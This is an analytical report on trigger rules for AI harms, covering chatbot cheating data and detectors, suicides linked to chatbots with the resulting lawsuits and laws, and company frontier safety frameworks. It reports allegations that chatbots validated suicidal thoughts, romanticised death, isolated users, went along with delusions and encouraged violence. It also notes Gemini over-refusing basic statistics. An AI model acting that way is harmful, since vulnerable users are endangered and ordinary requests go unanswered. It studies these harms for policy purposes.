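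American surveys give different figures for how many students use chatbots for schoolwork. *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 54% had done so. College Board's *New Research* (2025) reported 84% for the same year. The gap is probably due partly to age, since College Board surveyed only high-school students while Pew included younger ones, and partly to Pew's narrower question about chatbots. The trend is also uncertain. Small (2026), in *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now ‘Normal’*, wrote that use had doubled in a year, but Pew's earlier question had covered only ChatGPT.

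Pew also found that 59% of teenagers thought students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) pointed out that Pew didn't ask teenagers whether they had used chatbots to write their own essays. The 59% measures what teenagers believe about each other. Among those who used chatbots for schoolwork, the figure was 76%, either because they know more about the cheating or because they assume others behave as they do.

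### Whether cheating increased

Cheating was very common before chatbots. About 64% of more than 70,000 American high-school students surveyed between 2002 and 2015 said they had cheated on a test, according to Piedmont Exedra's *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (2024). Denise Pope, whose organisation Challenge Success has surveyed schools for over 15 years, told Stanford Graduate School of Education that 60 to 70% of students had long reported at least one kind of cheating in the previous month. In 2023 the figure was about the same or slightly lower.

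*Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024) compared anonymous surveys from three American high schools before and after ChatGPT's release and found that self-reported cheating was relatively stable. The follow-up, *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026), covered 4,354 students at six schools a year and a half after the release and concluded that AI had not altered patterns of cheating.

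These studies are the best evidence against a wave of cheating, and strong evidence against predictions that one would come within months. But they count students who cheat in at least one way, so they can barely detect changes in how or how often students cheat. A student who switched from copying a friend's homework to copying a chatbot's is counted once in both surveys, as is one who went from cheating once a month to cheating every evening. Students who don't consider pasting a chatbot's text to be cheating may not report it. The follow-up also describes schools in about mid-2024, before much of the growth in chatbot use.

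The Russell Group is made up of 24 of Britain's leading research universities. Its members recorded 2,053 punishments for using AI in 2024/25, up from around 700 the year before, according to The Tab's *UCL and Imperial among four Russell Group universities to expel students* (2026). The 2024/25 figure is about one student in 170. The Times obtained the data through freedom-of-information requests, and seven of the universities kept no record of such cases.

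HEPI's 12% is about twenty times as high. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because HEPI asked students whether they had ever pasted in AI text, and some of those who had done so had permission. Even if half of the 12% had permission and the others each did it in only one year of a three-year degree, about 2% of students would break the rules each year, and universities would have punished fewer than a third of them.

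Recorded cases can also rise because staff change how they fill in forms. At Edinburgh, proven misconduct cases involving AI rose from 19 in 2022/23 to 78 the next year and 245 the year after, but the university warned that staff had become more consistent in using the AI category. In the last of those years, all other cases fell from 739 to 550, roughly offsetting the rise in AI cases. The totals could mean that some students switched from older ways of cheating to chatbots, or that staff relabelled the same offences.

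### Detectors and markers

OpenAI released a tool for detecting AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. The company reported that the tool correctly flagged 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If a university had run it on 1,000 essays, 120 of them written by chatbots, it would have flagged about 31 of the 120 and about 79 of the 880 honest essays. Roughly seven in ten of the accused students would have been innocent, because honest essays far outnumbered the chatbot ones.

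Companies selling AI detectors claimed much better results. But in 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for an English-language test, and on average the detectors labelled 61% of them as AI-written. They made hardly any mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. The sample was small and the software has changed since, but the result should worry any university with many foreign students. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of human work would flag 1,000 essays a year at a university whose students handed in 100,000 honest ones.

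Human markers do not reliably spot chatbot answers. Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading invented 33 students and submitted unedited ChatGPT answers to real online psychology exams in their names. The markers failed to flag 94% of the ChatGPT scripts, which on average scored about half a grade boundary higher than those of real students. The chatbot did worse than real students only in the final-year module. The study covered one subject at one university, but the markers didn't know about it, which makes it more realistic than asking them to tell AI essays from human ones.

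Some universities are giving up on detection software. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in deciding to leave Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker most British universities once used. Westminster called the company's AI detectors "probabilistic rather than conclusive". Newcastle was worried about what Turnitin might do with students' work, though Turnitin denied using it to train a chatbot. Wider problems with cost also contributed, so the decisions weren't only about accuracy.

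Detectors may still frighten people who haven't cheated. In HEPI's latest survey, 42% of students said the risk of an accusation made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier. One student who had never used AI for an assignment worried constantly that a detector would flag her work, and another avoided certain words.

### What institutions changed instead

In the HEPI survey, 65% of students agreed that their university had changed assessment a lot because of AI. According to *AI in schools*, many institutions went back to supervised exams, and sales boomed for blue books, the paper booklets in which American students write exam answers. Other institutions now set some assignments that exclude AI and some that require it.

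There is some evidence that supervision works, though most of it comes from the universities themselves. ITWeb's *SA varsities tighten policies as AI-related cheating grows* reports that the University of Johannesburg found most of its cases in take-home essays, online quizzes and coding tasks, and comparatively few in closely supervised exams. The University of Cape Town had seen no rise in exam cases and credited strict supervision, but the University of Pretoria had seen more cheating with AI in tests and exams as well. Supervisors also have to be able to see the technology. An expert quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) called a New Zealand case involving smart glasses "the tip of the iceberg".

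Supervision has drawbacks too. Students can't write a research paper in a two-hour exam, and online classes that never meet can't be supervised in person. One statistics professor told 404 Media that he was glad to have moved essays into class because he put more effort into his comments when he knew a student had written the work, though marking took him longer.

Take-home work has survived with looser checks. According to Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), which covers the procedures of all 140 British universities, institutions rely increasingly on students' declarations, oral examinations and confessions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. Declarations can be uninformative. When Nathan Schmidt, a university lecturer, asked students to explain how and why they had used ChatGPT, most wrote something like "Used ChatGPT for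 ideas". He openly allowed ChatGPT at first but later banned it, the opposite of what New York did.

Honest grades don't guarantee that students learn. *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes research on more than 26,000 Chinese high-school students. After six months with AI, students finished each assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64 and got better marks, but their monthly exam scores had fallen by a fifth. Their entrance-exam results fell by as much, though the full drop took two years to develop. A fall of about 1.4 standard deviations is very large for education research, so other researchers should try to reproduce it before schools rely on the number. *AI in schools* mentions an Australian study in which exam scores rose and marks for written reports fell by almost ten points.

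The Decoder sees the Chinese results as support for the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wants schools to stop policing homework and do most of their grading in class. He argues that students who expect a test without AI will stay motivated to learn. That may be right, but the Chinese students' scores fell even though they already faced monthly exams and a high-stakes entrance exam. Grading in class keeps homework done with AI from inflating grades, but schools may still need another way to make homework useful.

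### A trigger for 2022

Recorded cases of cheating and school marks would both have been poor triggers. If a university had promised to act when recorded cases passed some number, staff who searched harder would have set off the alarm sooner, and the university could have avoided it by keeping no records. Seven Russell Group universities kept no such records. Officials can also disagree about what a case means. A spokesperson for the University of South Africa told ITWeb that its cases showed the strength of its monitoring. School marks would have been even worse, since in China homework marks improved while learning declined.

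British universities could have used a survey as the trigger, agreeing to act once one in ten undergraduates admitted putting AI text straight into assessed work. HEPI's survey would have set off that alarm in early 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, when 12% admitted it. That result would have been marginal, because with about 1,000 respondents the true figure could easily have been 10%. A 5% threshold would have set off the alarm a year earlier. With either threshold, students would have had less reason to answer honestly once they knew that admitting it might bring back exams.

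A test like the one at Reading would have been better. In 2022 a university could have promised to slip chatbot answers into the marking pile for each course once a year. If most of them passed and markers flagged fewer than half, at least half the marks on that course would have to come from supervised or oral work from the next academic year. The judge could be the external examiner, an academic from another university who already checks standards on British courses and has less to lose from an awkward result. The trigger is a tripwire capability in Karnofsky's sense, because it depends on what the chatbot can do and not on how many students have used it yet. Courses where the chatbot did badly, as it did in Reading's final-year module, would not have to change.

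This design is easier to propose with hindsight. In November 2022 few lecturers were thinking about chatbots, and someone would have needed to write the rule before ChatGPT existed. But the rule needn't have mentioned chatbots. Students had been buying essays from ghostwriters for years, and a university that tested its markers with bought essays could have used the same procedure for chatbots.

During the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, Chinese technology companies including Alibaba and ByteDance switch off features such as image recognition, which students could use to cheat by photographing a question. The exam timetable is the trigger, so nobody has to decide whether cheating has become serious. Companies also lose less business to one another when they all switch off at once, as with a market-wide trading halt. The arrangement covers only a few days a year and doesn't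 address cheating on homework.

### The case for adapting gradually

Schools arguably did well to have no trigger. Most teachers didn't know in 2022 what chatbots were good for, and many first responded by blocking them. If New York had made its block a binding rule, with the one-year delay on weakening changes suggested earlier for AI agreements, Banks's reversal in May 2023 would not have taken effect until May 2024. Pupils would have lost a year of supervised practice with a tool that most of them could use at home anyway. Among British students, 49% now think AI has improved their experience of university, and 16% think it has made it worse. The surveys that found stable rates of cheating also suggest that the emergency was smaller than it looked.

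This is a good argument against committing in advance to a drastic response to a technology nobody yet understands. It is weaker against the yearly test, which would require a university to change how it awards marks but leave everyone free to use chatbots for learning. If the rule proved excessive, the university would have paid for some unnecessary exams, but it could drop them the following year.

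Gradual adaptation also had drawbacks. For three years, universities graded take-home work without knowing how much of it students had written, and honest students complained to HEPI's pollsters that classmates who used AI were scoring higher. Lecturers set their own rules course by course. The case for a trigger here is only moderately strong, because it is unknown how many students learned less as a result. Universities can also recover from a few years of unreliable grades, whereas some other harms from chatbots are irreversible. A contributor to Times Higher Education complained in *While we worry about plagiarism, AI coaches suicide* that universities had focused on cheating and neglected chatbots' effects on students' mental health.

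## Suicides linked to chatbots

In August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the cognitive scientist and AI industry critic Gary Marcus predicted that the first death linked to a chatbot would come in 2023, perhaps by suicide. WIRED published the prediction that December. In late March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported a suicide linked to a chatbot. Marcus later called his prediction on target in *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, though he granted that the cause was hard to prove.

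Marcus had named an event in advance, but nobody had attached a response to it. No company had agreed to change its product if he turned out to be right, and no regulator had agreed to investigate. The prediction was also easier to fulfil than it sounds, because it required only a link between a chatbot and a death. ChatGPT reportedly had about 100 million users by early 2023. In a group that size, around 9,000 people a year would die by suicide if chatbots had no effect at all, and some of them were bound to have talked to one. (Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour, and many other countries have similar lines.)

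### The cases and where they stand

The Belgian was a man in his thirties who had become very anxious about climate change. His widow told the newspaper La Libre that he had talked for about six weeks with a chatbot on the app Chai, and that she believed he would still be alive without those conversations. Mathieu Michel, the Belgian secretary of state for digitalisation, called the death "a serious precedent". The company behind the app added a notice about crisis support. No court seems to have examined the widow's account, but journalists saw chat records that support it.

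The American cases did reach the courts, and the table gives six of them. The list is not complete.

| Who died | Age | Company sued | Death | Lawsuit | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Peralta | 13 | Character.AI | November 2023 | September 2025 | Settled in January 2026 |
| Sewell Setzer III | 14 | Character.AI | February 2024 | October 2024 | Settled in January 2026 |
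| Adam Raine | 16 | OpenAI | April 2025 | August 2025 | Pending in San Francisco |
| Jonathan Gavalas | 36 | Google | October 2025 | March 2026 | No outcome reported |
| Austin Gordon | 40 | OpenAI | November 2025 | January 2026 | No outcome reported |
| Mathias Habib | 15 | OpenAI | April 2026 | October 2026 | Pending in San Francisco |

Setzer's mother sued Character.AI, a company whose users create AI characters and talk to them. His parents allege that one of these characters groomed and exploited him during a long relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Lawyers still disagree about whether she also held the chatbot to be a product. National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that she did, because the claims were about its design, while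 Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The case settled before she ruled on the merits, so it did not determine whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

Raine's parents filed the first suit of this kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT validated their son's self-destructive thoughts and isolated him from people close to him. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company argued that, to the extent any cause could be identified, his own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both this claim and the parents' allegations could be true, since a chatbot can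 recommend a helpline and then continue a harmful conversation.

The later cases vary. Gavalas's family alleges that he developed a relationship with Google's Gemini, which then encouraged his suicide and acts of mass violence. Google replied that AI models are not perfect and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis line, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). Gordon's mother alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* reported that OpenAI called his death "very tragic" and said it was reviewing the filings. Another mother sued OpenAI in June 2026 over her daughter's death.

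Habib, a Lebanese schoolboy, had used ChatGPT only occasionally for almost three years. His parents allege that from January 2026 it steered him from a Roman philosopher's book towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, according to his parents, the police named prolonged, personalised philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor. That would be the closest thing to an official finding in any of these cases, but the public knows of it only through the family.

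In early 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate the California suits against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight suits in the motion for coordination were wrongful-death claims, for people aged 16 to 48. By August Judge Ethan Schulman had approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, and by 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Not all of them concern deaths. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because makers of defective products can be liable even if they were careful. OpenAI argues that it provides a service.

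Eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. Their main accusation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. This may be easier to prove than the families' claims, because a state can try to show that a company misled parents without showing that a chatbot caused any particular death.

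### Why the cause is hard to establish

The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, which is roughly 9 in every 100,000. Suppose that chatbots have 1.2 billion users and that these users die by suicide at the same rate. The expected number of deaths among them is

1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 a year,

or nearly 300 a day, if chatbots play no part whatever. So it is not surprising by itself that some people who died had been using a chatbot.

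The figure is rough. Chatbot users are younger than the world's population, and suicide rates generally rise with age. Rates also differ severalfold between countries, and users aren't spread evenly across them. The figure also depends on who counts as a user, since someone who asks for a recipe once a month is very different from someone who talks to a companion for hours every night. Lonely or depressed people may use chatbots more than others do, which would raise the expected number.

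The small number of known cases doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. If chatbots raised the number of suicides among their users by just 1% from 108,000 a year, that would be about 1,080 extra deaths a year, far more than in all the lawsuits combined. The rise would be hard to detect in national statistics, because yearly totals often move by a few per cent for other reasons. A 1% fall would be equally hard to detect. Chatbots may well prevent some suicides by listening at night and suggesting a helpline, but those cases don't lead to lawsuits.

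The records of a single case don't settle whether the chatbot contributed either. Someone who is already suicidal is more likely to talk about it, so the most disturbing conversations will tend to come before deaths even if they do nothing to cause them. Investigators also usually have a complete log of what the chatbot wrote and a much thinner record of what happened at school or at home. But this doubt can be taken too far, because a person's despair and a chatbot's reply can both contribute. California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor, which need not be the only one.

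Better evidence would come from comparing users who died by suicide with similar users who didn't. Suppose independent researchers had the conversations of 500 people who died and of 5,000 living users of the same ages who had also told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second had received replies that discouraged them from seeking help, the odds of having received such a reply would be about five times as high among those who died. Sicker people might still have received worse replies because they talked for longer, so the researchers would have to compare people with similar histories and conversations of similar length.

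Abrupt product changes might help too. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the suits, from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Researchers with access to the records could check whether its heaviest users contacted crisis services less often afterwards. Losing a familiar companion might itself upset some people, so researchers would need to follow users for months. OpenAI holds most of the data for either study.

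### What companies and researchers have measured

In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of its active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it then had. The same share of 1.2 billion users would be 1.8 million. OpenAI warned that such conversations are difficult to count because they are rare, and outsiders couldn't check the estimate because only the company had the conversations.

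In the same announcement, OpenAI reported testing its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader judged that the newest version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new version than from GPT-4o. These results are encouraging, although OpenAI chose the conversations and defined good behaviour. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71 to 77% of replies, so the outcome of any rule that relies on a judge could depend on who the judge is.

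Outside researchers have also tested chatbots. In a study published in August 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, wrote 30 questions about suicide, had clinicians rate how risky it would be to answer each, and put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest questions directly and never directly answered the most dangerous ones, but they were inconsistent on those in between. Gemini often declined to give even basic statistics. In another 2025 study, Jared Moore and colleagues found that language models, including newer and larger ones, sometimes went along with a user's delusions when they should have questioned them.

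Tests that use single questions can miss the most worrying situation, a conversation that lasts for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges, and in October it reported more than 95% reliability in longer conversations for the new model. All of these results show that companies can improve a chatbot's replies considerably within months. They don't show how current models behave, because they are about a year old or more and the companies have since replaced the models.

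### The responses and their delays

Most of the important responses came after a family made a case public, not directly after a death. The table therefore counts months from the Belgian newspaper report of March 2023, the Setzer suit of October 2024 and the Raine suit of August 2025.

| Date | Response | Since Belgian report | Since Setzer suit | Since Raine suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces crisis-line prompts and changes for minors | 19 | 0 | |
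| 11 September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies | 29 | 11 | Half a month |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | 30 | 11 | 1 |
| 5 November 2025 | New York's law on AI companions takes effect | 31 | 12 | 2 |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | 32 | 13 | 3 |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 243 takes effect | 33 | 14 | 4 |
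| 30 April 2026 | Senate committee approves the GUARD Act | 37 | 18 | 8 |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight state attorneys general sue OpenAI | 43 | 24 | 14 |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's rules on chatbots and minors take effect | 45 | 26 | 16 |

The last column makes the system look quicker than it was. Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, before Raine died, so Raine's case can't have prompted the bill, though it probably helped it pass. The FTC, which enforces American consumer-protection law, only demanded information about how the companies tested their chatbots and protected children, and did not accuse them of anything.

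SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, including referring them to crisis services. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. Consumer advocates consider the law friendly to the industry. Legislators introduced nearly 100 bills about chatbots in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), but NPR found that technology companies had heavy input into drafting many of the state bills modelled on SB 243, and that some of those already enacted exempt most of the popular chatbots.

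The GUARD Act is stricter. It would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, require them to verify users' ages, and impose criminal fines of up to $250,000 per offence on companies whose products push children towards self-harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed the bill and then approved it 22–0, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The full Senate does not seem to have voted on it by December. The House passed its own package of children's online safety rules, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) identified a competing Senate measure as an obstacle. In August a Senate committee approved four proposals, some covering chatbots, and several senators dismissed the House package as "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

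Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may still move faster than Congress.

In October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that forbids chatbots from claiming human emotions to minors, building emotional dependency or encouraging self-harm, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026). New Jersey legislators are considering a bill that would treat chatbots as products in liability suits under that state's law, but it has not passed either chamber, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.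 The bill would not decide the San Francisco cases, which depend on California law.

### Whether a trigger agreed in 2022 would have helped

A few people have described these deaths as warnings, though none of them could point to a response that anyone had promised in advance. Michel spoke of a precedent, and Marcus called Gordon's case "particularly alarming" because Gordon had reportedly tried to resist what the chatbot was telling him. Nate Soares, president of the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, told The Guardian in September 2025 that Raine's death showed an early form of a problem that would become catastrophic with more intelligent systems.

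Suppose governments had agreed on a fire alarm in 2022. The trigger would have had to concern what the chatbot did, because an alarm triggered by any chatbot user's suicide would go off nearly 300 times a day at today's numbers. The trigger might have been a credible report, with records, that a chatbot had encouraged someone who then died by suicide. If a panel of clinicians upheld the report, every company offering a companion chatbot would have 90 days to pass a test of the chatbot's replies to suicidal users or stop serving minors.

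If the panel had accepted the Belgian case at once, the deadline would have fallen in late June 2023, several months before Juliana Peralta died and eight months before Sewell Setzer did. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors 29 months after that date, so in theory a trigger would have shortened the delay by more than two years.

There are several reasons to discount this. The rule would have had to cover companies that barely existed, since Character.AI had opened to the public only in September 2022. However, the companion app Replika had been available since 2017 and could have served as an example. The Belgian was an adult using an app from a small firm, and larger companies would have said that his death had nothing to do with them or with children. His widow spoke anonymously, so the panel might have spent months obtaining the records.

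An alarm agreed in advance would also have achieved little if it had triggered the wrong response. In 2022 legislators would probably have asked companies to show a helpline number, which is roughly what Chai and Character.AI did after their first cases. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly urged Raine to seek help, and Google says Gemini referred Gavalas to a crisis line. If those claims are true, both chatbots would have satisfied such a rule.

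A trigger would have done more to shorten the time before anyone heard of a death. Peralta died in November 2023 and police analysed her phone, but her family did not sue until September 2025. Setzer's family sued eight months after his death, and Raine's more than four months after his. Until the suits, the companies may not have known of the deaths, and other families did not. Requiring companies and coroners to report such deaths to one office would have shortened this delay, whatever response followed.

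For a harm like this, a test is probably a better trigger than a death. Twice a year, a panel of clinicians could run long scripted conversations with each chatbot, posing as adults and as teenagers, and the company would have to restrict the product for minors if too many replies were dangerous. This is similar to the yearly check on exam markers suggested earlier for cheating, but the case for it is much stronger here because a death can't be undone. Because clinicians disagreed in OpenAI's tests, the panel would need several raters for each reply and a threshold well away from borderline cases. Companies might train their models on similar scripts, so the panel would have to write new ones each time.

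### Rare cases and general rules

Some critics think a few terrible cases are a poor basis for rules that affect hundreds of millions of people. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) warns against "moral panic" and argues that legislators are copying measures that failed for social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. In a survey that Scary Mommy cites, 37% of children had talked to a chatbot about their feelings or personal problems, and some of them may have nobody else to tell.

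The objection is strongest against measures that burden everyone. To keep minors away from a product, a company has to check adults' ages too, and may store copies of their identity documents. Alex Padilla, a US senator from California, raised this problem although he voted for the GUARD Act. Parental controls have drawbacks too. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that another bill in Congress would impose one style of parenting on all households.

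Uncertainty about whether chatbots cause suicides is a better reason to go slowly on bans, which would also remove whatever good the chatbots do, than to oppose rules about what a chatbot may say to a suicidal user. Deaths that anyone can link to a chatbot are rare, but conversations about suicide are common if more than a million people have one with a chatbot every week, and Kaplow thought precise rules were worth writing for common situations. A rule that chatbots must not encourage suicide would barely affect other users, and it can be justified without proving that a particular reply caused a particular death.

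### A duty to warn

Another proposal would require companies to tell someone when a user seems to be in danger or dangerous. The legal model is a California case. In 1969 a patient told his therapist at the University of California that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained him briefly, but nobody warned her, and he killed her. In 1976 the state's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. Lior, a legal scholar at Drexel University, asks whether AI companies should have the same duty, and favours a narrow version that begins when an automated system has flagged a user and a human has reviewed the case.

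Companies already flag worrying accounts. Gavalas's family alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks without the company restricting it. OpenAI had suspended the account of an 18-year-old who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, but reportedly didn't tell the police. Seven lawsuits over that shooting accuse OpenAI of negligence, according to Michigan Public (2026). Of the four parts of an alarm, the companies had a trigger and, at least sometimes, a judge, but no required response.

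Human review doesn't remove the errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) describes a suit in which a woman alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated her former boyfriend's account for dangerous content, and that an employee restored it the next day after deciding the deactivation was a mistake. She says he then threatened her and was arrested months later.

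False alarms would far outnumber correct ones. OpenAI's estimate implies that about 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the world suicide rate, about 1,400 of its 800 million users would die by suicide in an average week. Even if all of them had been flagged, only about 1 in 870 flagged users would die that week. Many of the rest would still be in real distress, and a kind message or a call from a counsellor might help them. Sending the police to all of them could do harm, since a visit from armed officers can frighten or endanger a person in crisis.

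Reviewing the flags would be expensive but possible. At ten minutes each, 1.2 million cases a week would take 200,000 hours, or about 5,000 full-time reviewers. Large social media companies have employed moderators on that scale. Finding 5,000 people who can judge suicide risk from a chat log would be harder, because even trained clinicians predict suicide poorly.

The loss of privacy does the most harm to the people the duty is meant to protect. A teenager whose parents are the source of the trouble may be worse off if a company alerts them. If users expect the company to pass on what they write, some will stop writing it, and they may not tell anyone else. Lior points out that a duty that depends on what a company knows gives the company a reason to monitor less. A rule could counter this by setting a minimum level of monitoring, but the company would then read more of everyone's conversations.

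OpenAI has adopted a limited version voluntarily. In September 2025 it said it would try to contact the parents of a minor with suicidal thoughts and, if it couldn't reach them and harm seemed imminent, the authorities. Habib's parents allege that it did not do this in the 23 days between his first direct question about suicide and his death. It is unclear whether it could have, since OpenAI might not have known how to contact a family in Lebanon. It would be easier to start with minors whose parents have linked accounts, because the company knows whom to call, and to let older users name a trusted person in advance.

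## Company safety thresholds and what happened when they were reached

AI companies had systems that flagged suicidal users but often no rule about what to do next. For a few larger dangers, chiefly biological weapons, hacking and AI that speeds up its own development, they have written such rules for themselves. They call these rules frontier safety frameworks, because they apply to the most capable, or "frontier", models. Twelve companies published one after the Seoul summit of 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The frameworks are the closest thing the industry has to fire alarms, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's were triggered in 2025 and 2026.

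### From a test result to an obligation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is a useful example because it is detailed and an OpenAI model has since reached the highest level it defines. OpenAI was still using the framework's definitions in September 2026. The framework covers only what the company calls severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to harm on that scale: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

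Each ability has two levels. A model is at High if it makes an existing danger considerably worse, for instance by giving someone with basic technical training real help in making a known biological weapon. It is at Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is at Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal.

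When OpenAI evaluates a new model, staff first run automated tests on a version that hardly ever refuses, to learn what the model could do if somebody got round its training. For each test, they have already chosen a score that suggests the model may have reached a given capability level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has reached the level or ask for a closer look, such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. The scores alone don't determine the decision, because the group also considers how good the tests are and whatever else it knows about the model.

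If the group decides the model is at High, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Staff then write a second report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works and the risk that remains. The group recommends whether to release the model, but the chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the final decision and can make it without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

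At the Critical threshold, OpenAI's rules apply even to models it doesn't plan to release. Until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

OpenAI's process has most of the parts of an alarm. It sets no deadline, but it hardly needs one, because the company can't sell the model until it has done the required work. The trigger is less precise than it looks, because words like "many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation. The judge is the weakest part, because OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of the advisory group for one-year terms, choose its chair, and may overrule it. The response is also much vaguer at Critical than at High. OpenAI gave several pages of example safeguards for High and none for Critical, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

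A commentary from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also said it was "very unclear" how much assurance OpenAI would need before trusting a safeguard against misuse. The 2025 framework gave safety drills lower priority than continuous attempts to break the safeguards. Such attempts probably find more technical flaws than drills, but they give managers no practice in stopping a project.

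### Precautions in 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first company framework to trigger stricter safeguards. Published in 2023, it sorts models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards for level 3. Its tests could no longer rule out, as they had for earlier models, that the model could substantially help a person with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, though Anthropic had not established that it could. The company added automated filters that block dangerous conversations about biology and tightened security around the model's weights.

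OpenAI did much the same two months later, in July, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. It had begun preparing in June, as its models approached the threshold. In December it said it would plan as though each new model could be a high risk for cybersecurity (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in that category.

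The companies kept these promises and chose caution despite the doubt. That matters because tests will often be inconclusive, and a company that waits for proof may wait too long. But caution cost the companies fairly little in these cases, because few paying customers need help with dangerous biology and both products still went on sale.

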